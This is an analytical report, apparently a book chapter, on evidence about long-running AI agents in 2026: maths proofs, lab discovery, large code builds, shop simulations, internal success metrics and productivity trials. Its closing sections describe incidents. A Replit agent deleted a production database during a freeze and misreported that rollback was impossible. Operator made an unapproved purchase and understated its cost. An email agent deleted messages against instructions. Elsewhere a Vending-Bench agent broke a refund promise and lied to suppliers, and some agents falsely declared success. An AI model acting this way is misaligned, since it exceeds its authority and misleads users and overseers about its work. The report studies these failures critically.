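The most impressive demonstrations of 2026 still use a loop of this kind, but with much better models and many agents at once. The best known concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether speeds in a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can.

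About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, running on an unreleased model. They could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their groups. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

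OpenAI's researchers made several decisions that mattered, although nobody guided the agents step by step. They assigned some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. They also set some easier problems, and about 100 agents solved one of these, on the related Euler equations, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler result. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that went on to find the proof.

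OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). As a rough check, the programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at the same price, though the internal model may cost more or less to run.

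The credit is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the Euler equations, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method, Scientific American reported. The underlying approach came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before they released it. OpenAI says that de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. The dispute affects how much of the idea can be credited to the agents, but not whether the proof is correct.

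### Why a proof checker helps so much

Most of what 10,000 agents write on a hard problem is presumably wrong or useless, and an imperfect checker does worst when correct results are rare, as the earlier retry calculation showed. If only one candidate proof in 10,000 is correct, a reviewer who accepts just 1% of the bad ones will approve about 100 wrong proofs for every correct one.

A proof in Lean is a kind of program, and a small core of the software checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. Unlike a referee's judgment, this check doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument sounds, who wrote it or how many failed attempts preceded it. Since the checker accepts practically no wrong proofs, the agents' unreliability makes the search take more work but doesn't make an accepted proof less trustworthy. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check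 gives mathematicians confidence that the Navier–Stokes result is correct.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. The Navier–Stokes proof, for instance, concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth external force. The official wording of the prize problem allows such a force, but a reader of the headlines might not expect one. Checking such a statement takes an expert far less time than checking the whole proof.

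### An enzyme with no known function

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced a finding that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, looking at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and are widely used in laboratories.

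*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a survey of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of the top candidates came from unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. A row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long, lay next to the gene for the enzyme. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, was also first noticed as an odd repeat. The transcripts show that Claude spotted the pattern by reading the DNA directly. Conventional software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it could easily have missed the pattern.

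Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying they also did "all of the lab work". They found that the repeats are highly active when a virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This is decent evidence that the system is real, but nobody yet knows what it does.

A claim about an enzyme is harder to check than a Lean proof, which anyone with a copy can recheck. Somebody has to obtain the DNA, grow the cells and interpret the measurements, and a negative result may mean only that the experiment went wrong. The main dispute became whether the finding was new, which a laboratory can't test. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that, according to the University of Copenhagen expert Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the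 finding matched work that his own team had shown to Claude. The team had studied these enzymes for four years. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

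Laboratory work can still produce a proper success rate when the test is simple. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. If Anthropic had published only the results for the best target, readers could not have known that every design failed on another target.

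### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups of related results. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent, unlike the Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

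OpenAI included Lean versions of many of the proofs, but not all. Its notes to the collection warned that results without one might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew one manuscript because a sign error invalidated an argument in it, and two others because they relied on a construction from it.

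The error rate of three out of 722, or 0.4%, includes only the errors found in the first day, and experts need months to read hundreds of research papers. If the full rate were that low, it would be excellent for a first draft. The withdrawals also show how one error can spread when agents build on each other's work.

An earlier exercise shows more clearly how hard such proofs are to judge by eye. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions whose authors had kept their solutions private. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". The company at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after seeing outside mathematicians' comments.

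### Agents that write large programs

Software is harder to check than a proof but easier than an enzyme, because automatic tests catch some of its faults and miss others. For long scientific computing runs, Anthropic advises developers to give the agent a trusted reference to measure its progress against. It also has the agent keep a file of notes that includes failed approaches, so that later sessions don't try them again.

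In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published the code of a C compiler written by 16 Claude agents working in parallel. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and it passed about 99% of the cases in most of the standard compiler test suites Carlini tried.

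The agents chose their own tasks and had no internet access, but Carlini had to put a lot of work into the tests. At one point all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while building the Linux kernel and kept overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini changed the setup so that GCC, an established compiler, built most of the kernel's files and the new compiler built the rest. Each agent could then look for bugs in different files. This solution required a finished, trusted compiler to compare against, which a team building something new would not have.

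Carlini also listed the compiler's faults. It relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a runnable file, were still unreliable. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones. After the release, users found that on some machines it could not compile "Hello world", a program that only prints a short message, because it looked for standard files in the wrong place.

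A month earlier Cursor, which makes a code editor, had announced a web browser that hundreds of agents built in about a week, writing over a million lines of code. The announcement showed the browser displaying simple websites, but programmers who downloaded the code found that it didn't compile. Cursor's engineers fixed the build within days, and outsiders could then run the browser and open real pages, with visible glitches. Critics also pointed out that the browser used existing open-source components for some of the work, so the claim that it was built "from scratch" was an overstatement.

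### Agents that run a shop

Running a shop tests whether an agent can stay sensible for months. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the first study, in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, though its worst run lost money. Runs often failed after a small mistake, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. In one, the agent decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures did not cluster around the time when the context window filled, so a shortage of memory can't fully explain them.

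A harder version simulates a full year. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on it in February 2026, a record at the time. Andon Labs read the transcripts and found that the agent had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and had lied to suppliers to get better prices. This raised its bank balance, which is the only thing the benchmark scores.

In Project Vend, Claude ran a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves. Over about a month in 2025, the shop's assets fell from $1,000 to less than $800 under Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. A second phase used newer models and better tools and added locations in New York and London, and by the end of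 the year the business had mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic thought the most useful change was forcing the agent to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. People still had to rescue the shopkeeping agent from bad deals, including a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which is illegal in the United States.

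The two trials complement each other. Andon Labs can repeat its simulation and average the results, but the simulated customers and suppliers are software. The customers in Anthropic's trial were real people who enjoyed tricking the agent, but the people running the trial kept changing the setup. Those changes may have contributed as much to the recovery as the newer models did.

### Whether anyone measures the defects

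In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, argues that long coding runs look successful mainly because nobody checks them closely enough. He calls the problem "silent failing", in which the agent gets something wrong, declares success and carries on, and later work builds on the error. In cases where he was reasonably sure nobody had stepped in, he found that the agents had not done the work reliably. He cites the browser and the compiler, and says neither worked. He sees no corroborated evidence that anyone has achieved reliable autonomy on long tasks.

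Gorman recommends mutation testing, which measures whether a program's tests would notice a fault. The tester makes many small deliberate changes, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests after each one. If the tests catch only 600 of 1,000 planted faults, a real fault of the same kind has roughly a 40% chance of going unnoticed. For a million lines of unread code, this is a much better check than whether the screenshots look right.

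Developers who published their code can partly answer these criticisms. The compiler built Linux, though with help from GCC at one stage, so saying that it "didn't work" is too harsh. Carlini also disclosed its main faults himself and never offered it as a replacement for a real compiler. Cursor's engineers later explained that they had tolerated errors on purpose. When they required every change to be free of errors, hundreds of agents waited for each other or fixed the same trivial faults. Allowing a small, steady rate of errors kept the work moving, and a final pass could fix them before release.

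That is a reasonable way to organise the work, but it only succeeds if the final pass happens and finds most of the errors. Cursor published a version that didn't compile, so this evidently hadn't happened. The evidence supports Gorman's claim that these runs have so far produced large programs that partly work, with an unknown number of defects. But two experiments from early 2026 can't support his further suggestion that no similar technology will ever be reliable on long tasks.

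### What a demonstration should disclose

A reader needs to know the number of attempts, including those on tasks where the agent made no progress. OpenAI's reporting of this improved during 2026. In August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that the tokens needed to solve its ten problems would cost about $2,000, or $200 each, but the company did not say how many attempts had failed, as Willison (2026) noted. For the October release, OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 groups of results correspond to a success rate of about 9%.

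The October figure of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result apparently covers only the successes. If each failed problem used as much time, the total counting failures was about 32 hours per successful group. Tokens may not be the main expense. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that Anthropic let the models use up to 12,500 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s in a single 48-hour session for the protein designs.

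Human help is harder to quantify, and words such as "autonomous" are too broad to describe it. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes run is useful because it describes the prompts and records when researchers moved agents or shared ideas between groups. For a coding run, the equivalent would be a log of every message and every change to the tests after the start. The account should also include human work at the end of the run. For example, people helped turn the August results into manuscripts before the model produced the Lean versions.

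Finally, the developer should explain who or what checked the result, and which parts nobody has checked. For mathematics, this can be a label on each manuscript showing whether Lean has accepted it. For software, it means releasing the code with results on tests the agents never saw. Errors will turn up later in either case, so the developer must keep correcting the record. OpenAI announced the three withdrawals in a public history file that it keeps with its manuscripts.

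## Records and experiments from everyday work

A company that logs its agents' work can count the failures that a public demonstration leaves out. However, the success rates it finds also depend on which tasks its staff give the agents and how soon they step in.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, covers the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. It estimates their unassisted success, the share of delegated tasks that they complete without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

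| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These hours, like METR's horizons, measure human working time, not how long the agent ran. Reporters sometimes confuse the two. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote of tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours" when covering an earlier set of these figures.

OpenAI had explained its approach in September, in a report with the same main title. An agentic classifier, presumably a model that can look through a session's record, decided whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would take and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also dropped any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the rates in the two reports don't form a single series.

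Leaving out uncertain outcomes could skew the success rate considerably. If the classifier couldn't judge a fifth of the tasks and found 46% success among the rest, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The classifier's mistakes would distort low rates most. If it mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a true rate of 45% comes out as 46%, but a true rate of 4% comes out as 13%. In that case the agents improved more than the table suggests.

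A task that doesn't count as an unassisted success may still have succeeded with help. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Some interventions may be unnecessary, since a researcher in a hurry may correct a mistake that the agent would have fixed itself.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which overlooks the tasks that agents finished with help.

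The 79% may also overstate how well the agents perform. If most training runs go smoothly, an agent that always reports "no problems" will usually be right, and the share of real problems it catches would be the more useful figure. An agent writing inference code has no such easy way to succeed, because the code must be fast as well as correct, and a slow version can pass every ordinary test.

Agents that succeed less than half the time can still be useful when someone checks their work. By the earlier calculation, delegating a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success saves time if checking the result takes less than about 83 minutes. OpenAI's researchers behave as if agents are worth using. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher's usage in October would have cost $2,400 a day at public prices. In a survey of 101 people,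 the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months.

The same researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so a researcher who spent the whole workday reviewing their output would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

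### Whether the agents or the tasks changed

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which could affect the overall success rate considerably because agents do much better at some kinds of work than others. Suppose a team delegates only inference code in March, but by October 40% of its delegated tasks are monitoring jobs and the rest are still inference code. If the success rates stay at 25% for inference code and 79% for monitoring, the team's overall rate rises from 25% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

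Researchers changed what they delegated to agents during the year. In September, OpenAI reported notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help. More monitoring tasks would tend to raise the success rate. OpenAI also reported that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower it. Sorting the tasks by human time removes some of the second effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

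A company benefits when its researchers get better at delegating, even if the model stays the same. A researcher who has learned to specify tasks properly, or not to delegate those the agent can't do, wastes less time on failures. But a newcomer using the same agent wouldn't get the same success rate.

The agents very likely also improved, because success rose in both length bands and independent benchmark scores rose over the same months. To separate the causes, OpenAI could save a sample of the tasks delegated in March, with the files as they were at the time, and run October's agents on them. The tasks would be identical, although nobody would be available to answer the agents' questions.

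### What Claude leads at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a different measure, the share of AI research and development that AI itself performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader then assigned a level on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work).

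By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index weights tasks by human working time.

This figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46% because it has a different denominator. Suppose one company gives agents half of its work and gets a usable result half the time, while another gives them a quarter and nearly always gets one. Agents complete about a quarter of the work at both companies, but their success rates are 50% and nearly 100%. Anthropic's index is more like the share of all work completed, while OpenAI's measure is more like the success rate. The index also allows for supervision, whereas OpenAI's measure excludes any task in which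 someone stepped in.

Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's contribution, which adds some doubt. The experiments on self-critique found that models tend to judge their own output leniently, though here the grader assessed how much Claude had done, not how well. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for a little leniency to explain, unless the grader's standard shifted. The rise could still partly reflect many tasks crossing a threshold at about the same time. If Claude's share of the work on a task grew from 45% to 55%, the task might move up a level even though the responsible person's working day hardly changed.

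Leading the work also doesn't guarantee that the research goes faster. METR had access to internal evidence on this question, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might have disagreed even with full access.

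### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

Internal records suggest much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued that the gap is enormous and growing, and that forecasters should rely on the records. He used OpenAI's report and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time on benchmarks with the length they complete at that rate in work inside OpenAI and Google. He converted the leading models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, into METR-style horizons, and got 26.7 hours for 1 September. He puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. These horizons describe how often agents succeed, as OpenAI's success rates do and Anthropic's index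 does not. But the two companies' staff delegate different work, so the difference between 12 and 9 minutes doesn't show that OpenAI has the better agents.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve has two adjustable numbers, so the two length bands are just enough to fit it. If tasks of 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes stand for the two bands, the curve gives these horizons:

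| | March | October | October, if 15% of tasks were impossible and are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 3 hours 31 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 34 minutes |

The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so they are very uncertain, but 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The table helps explain why he finds progress slow. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only moderately slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest trend, but the 80% horizon hardly moved because the October curve is much flatter. Longer tasks became far more feasible, while the estimated failure rate on short ones stayed high.

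In an addendum, Naam addresses the objection that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver, or describe a job so vaguely that nobody could do it without asking a question. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. The last column of the table shows a milder case, in which leaving out 15% of tasks doubles the 80% horizon to about half an hour, still far below 26.7 hours.

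People may also delegate tasks they expect to be hard. Once an agent can handle routine bug fixes, a researcher can include them in a larger request and use separate sessions for speculative ideas. Trying these ideas takes the researcher little effort, especially with four agents running at once, so a low success rate may reflect the difficulty of the tasks they chose. If researchers keep delegating harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate can stay flat even when progress is rapid. This would affect estimates of both the level and the growth of horizons, but nobody has published a measure of how much harder the delegated tasks have become.

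The human time estimates may explain more of the gap. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the project, that ratio would turn a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes into 11 to 40 hours of a contractor's time. The top of that range, a working week, is about what METR's benchmark gives for GPT-6 Astra. The 80% horizon of 16 minutes would become 1 hour 20 minutes to 5 hours. The largest ratio probably doesn't apply to every task, but the comparison is hardly fair without some adjustment.

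Naam's benchmark figure, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, is itself an extrapolation and not a METR measurement. At the usual ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours. Naam's more careful comparison, which matches the benchmark estimate to the models concerned, gives lower ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This applies even more to horizons inferred from other tests.

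The records also come from only two companies. Naam also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of both. He can't test this, and he criticises Anthropic for publishing less detail than OpenAI.

A gap of 133 times is therefore a poor estimate of how far benchmarks overstate agents' usefulness. The adjustments above could shrink it to a single-digit factor, but only with generous assumptions at each step. They weaken Naam's practical advice less than his ratios. A manager who reads that an agent has an 80% horizon of several hours shouldn't expect it to finish four out of five tasks that would take a person an afternoon.

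### How far deployed agents run alone

Researchers at AI companies are unusual users because they have the newest models and little need to worry about cost. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied ordinary deployments through a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. The developers of 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation, and they named reliability as their biggest challenge.

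A limit of ten steps makes sense because errors compound, and a person who checks after every tenth step can correct mistakes before the agent builds on them. The survey is therefore better evidence of the reliability companies demand than of the longest run their agents could manage. It also covers systems built in 2025 or earlier, with models several generations behind the current ones.

Anthropic measured autonomy from usage data in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The median stretch of unattended work in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits contributed to it along with better models.

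New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because they can reject an action before it happens. Without those approvals, users have to watch for trouble and step in when they see it.

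This makes run length an ambiguous sign of trust. A 45-minute run may mean that the user has good reason to rely on the agent, or just that the user is away. Anthropic also found that on the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Asking helps reliability, since a question wastes less time than a finished piece of work based on a wrong guess, but it also shortens the unattended run.

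Some evidence from Anthropic's own staff suggests that Claude Code achieved better results with less help. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The two changes together are harder to explain away than either alone. If users had intervened less because they had become careless, for example, one would expect the success rate to fall. The changes in delegation that complicate OpenAI's figures could also have affected these.

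OpenAI's wider usage data shows people attempting longer work in 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures don't measure how often the agents succeeded. They do show that many people found the results good enough to keep making requests, though some of the growth comes from new users trying ambitious requests for the first time.

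### Real work judged by the people who need it

A company can learn more by giving agents its own past work and applying its normal standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announces such a test from November 2026, in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

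This supports Naam's view that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee usable office work, and unlike his comparison, it needs no conversion between horizons. But an employee standard is demanding. A draft that needs an hour of correction fails it, even if writing the same draft from scratch would have taken a day. Epoch's research and writing also require much more judgment than a typical bug fix, so a software company might find its agents closer to meeting this standard.

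Another study by Epoch AI covers only accepted work, in this case 7,524 pull requests (proposed code changes) that OpenAI merged into its public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long one experienced engineer without AI would have needed to reproduce each change. By these estimates, on a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours.

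Merged code has at least passed whatever review the project requires, so it is better evidence than a count of lines written. But counting only merged code leaves out rejected changes and abandoned sessions, so it can't give a success rate. The estimates also depend on the size of the final change. If an agent writes 600 lines where an expert would have needed 60, a model that estimates the time to reproduce all 600 may credit the contributor with far too much work. The trend is probably real, because the amounts are large and Codex users also began making much longer requests, but the figure of "24 hours of work" deserves some scepticism.

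### Experiments with and without AI

To find out whether agents still save time after people review and fix their work, researchers need to compare similar tasks done with and without agents. METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

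The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that it would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of their time prompting it, waiting for it and reading code that they then threw away. The models predate most of the progress described in this section, and most of the developers used an editor that kept them more closely involved than a current agent would.

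The developers' mistaken belief about the time they lost in 2025 is more relevant now than the loss itself. They reviewed the work carefully and knew the code better than anyone, yet they misjudged the effect on their own speed by almost 40 percentage points. This is a good reason to treat surveys cautiously, including the one in which OpenAI's researchers said what they would give up to keep their agents. People may remember the task an agent finished in five minutes and forget the several half-hours they spent correcting its work on other tasks.

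METR repeated the trial with newer tools. In its February 2026 update, it estimated that developers from the first trial now worked 18% faster with AI (95% interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and that new recruits worked 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no effect, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggested, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up.

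To see how strong this effect could be, suppose AI saves half the time on one task in three and nothing on the others, and all the tasks take equally long without AI. The average saving is 17%. If developers withhold half of the tasks that would benefit, only one in five of the remaining tasks benefits, and the measured saving drops to 10%. METR also found that developers increasingly ran agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer had a clear meaning.

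METR's pilot of 30 November, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used a design that avoids these problems. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Since METR chose the task and gave everyone a model, participants could not hold back tasks best suited to AI, and nobody had to work without it.

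People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is evidence that a better model makes people working with an agent more productive, even counting the time they spend handling its mistakes. But the pilot compares two models rather than AI with no AI. Progress on its task can also be measured with a stopwatch, and participants can discover that an agent's change is useless by running the script. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about work in which mistakes stay hidden.

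### More code and what becomes of it

Trials last hours or weeks, so they can miss faults that turn up later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

The unchanged share of reverts is encouraging evidence for agents whose work people review. If AI had filled the firm's code with serious faults that slipped past reviewers, developers would probably have reverted a larger share of changes. But because the number of changes doubled, so did the number of reverts. A team that merged 1,000 changes and reverted 20 would now merge 2,000 and revert 40, and customers would notice the increase if each revert disrupted their service.

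Reverts also miss many faults, because developers usually revert a change when it breaks something visibly and soon. They may fix a smaller fault with another change, which would count as more output, and they may not discover a security weakness for years. Developers can also meet the order to double output by splitting one large change into two, which would raise the count without producing more software. Smaller changes are generally safer to merge, so splitting them could hide a decline in the quality of the code.

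Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether more coding leads to more finished software. MIT Sloan reported their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. With the 180% increase, developers did more than twice as much coding per release as before.

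Unreliable agents could cause that difference. If much of the new code is wrong, the extra activity will go into repairs, and developers will discard a good deal of the code before release. But the same figures would appear if agents wrote perfect code and a company had only one person able to approve a release, or if developers used the agents' code to add more features to each version instead of releasing more often. The study can't distinguish these explanations without a record of what happened to each change. The downloads are also a poor test of reliability, since a program can work perfectly and have no users.

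## Failures in use and the safeguards against them

An agent that can write to a live database, empty an inbox or pay with a saved credit card may do damage that is much harder to undo than a faulty code merge, which a developer can usually revert. Users, vendors and reporters have described five such failures since 2025 in enough detail to trace what the agent did and which check was missing.

### A database deleted during a freeze

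In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the coding agent of Replit, whose platform builds software from written descriptions. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to the live system. But the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports. By the agent's own account, it ran commands without permission after some queries came back empty.

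The agent was working in development, where programmers test changes, but its commands also reached the production database that real users depend on. The freeze evidently worked only if the model followed it. Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, but he might have lost it permanently if he had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive then announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

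### An unapproved grocery order

In an early-2025 column reprinted by the NZ Herald, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* described asking Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to grocery services that had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order. It switched to Instacart, found a dozen for $13.19 and bought them. With delivery, a tip and fees, the order came to $31.43.

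Fowler learned of the purchase from his credit card app, and he mentions no refund. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, but acknowledged that it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The safeguard apparently depended on the model to trigger it. Operator also understated the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. As in Lemkin's case, the user couldn't rely on the agent's report of what it had done.

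### An instruction lost in a summary

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). This worked for weeks in a test inbox. In February 2026 she connected her real, larger inbox, and the agent started deleting messages.

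According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said that compaction removed her instruction. Presumably the larger inbox filled the context window and the summary left out the instruction, as often happened in the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied. A test inbox too small to fill the window could not have revealed the problem.

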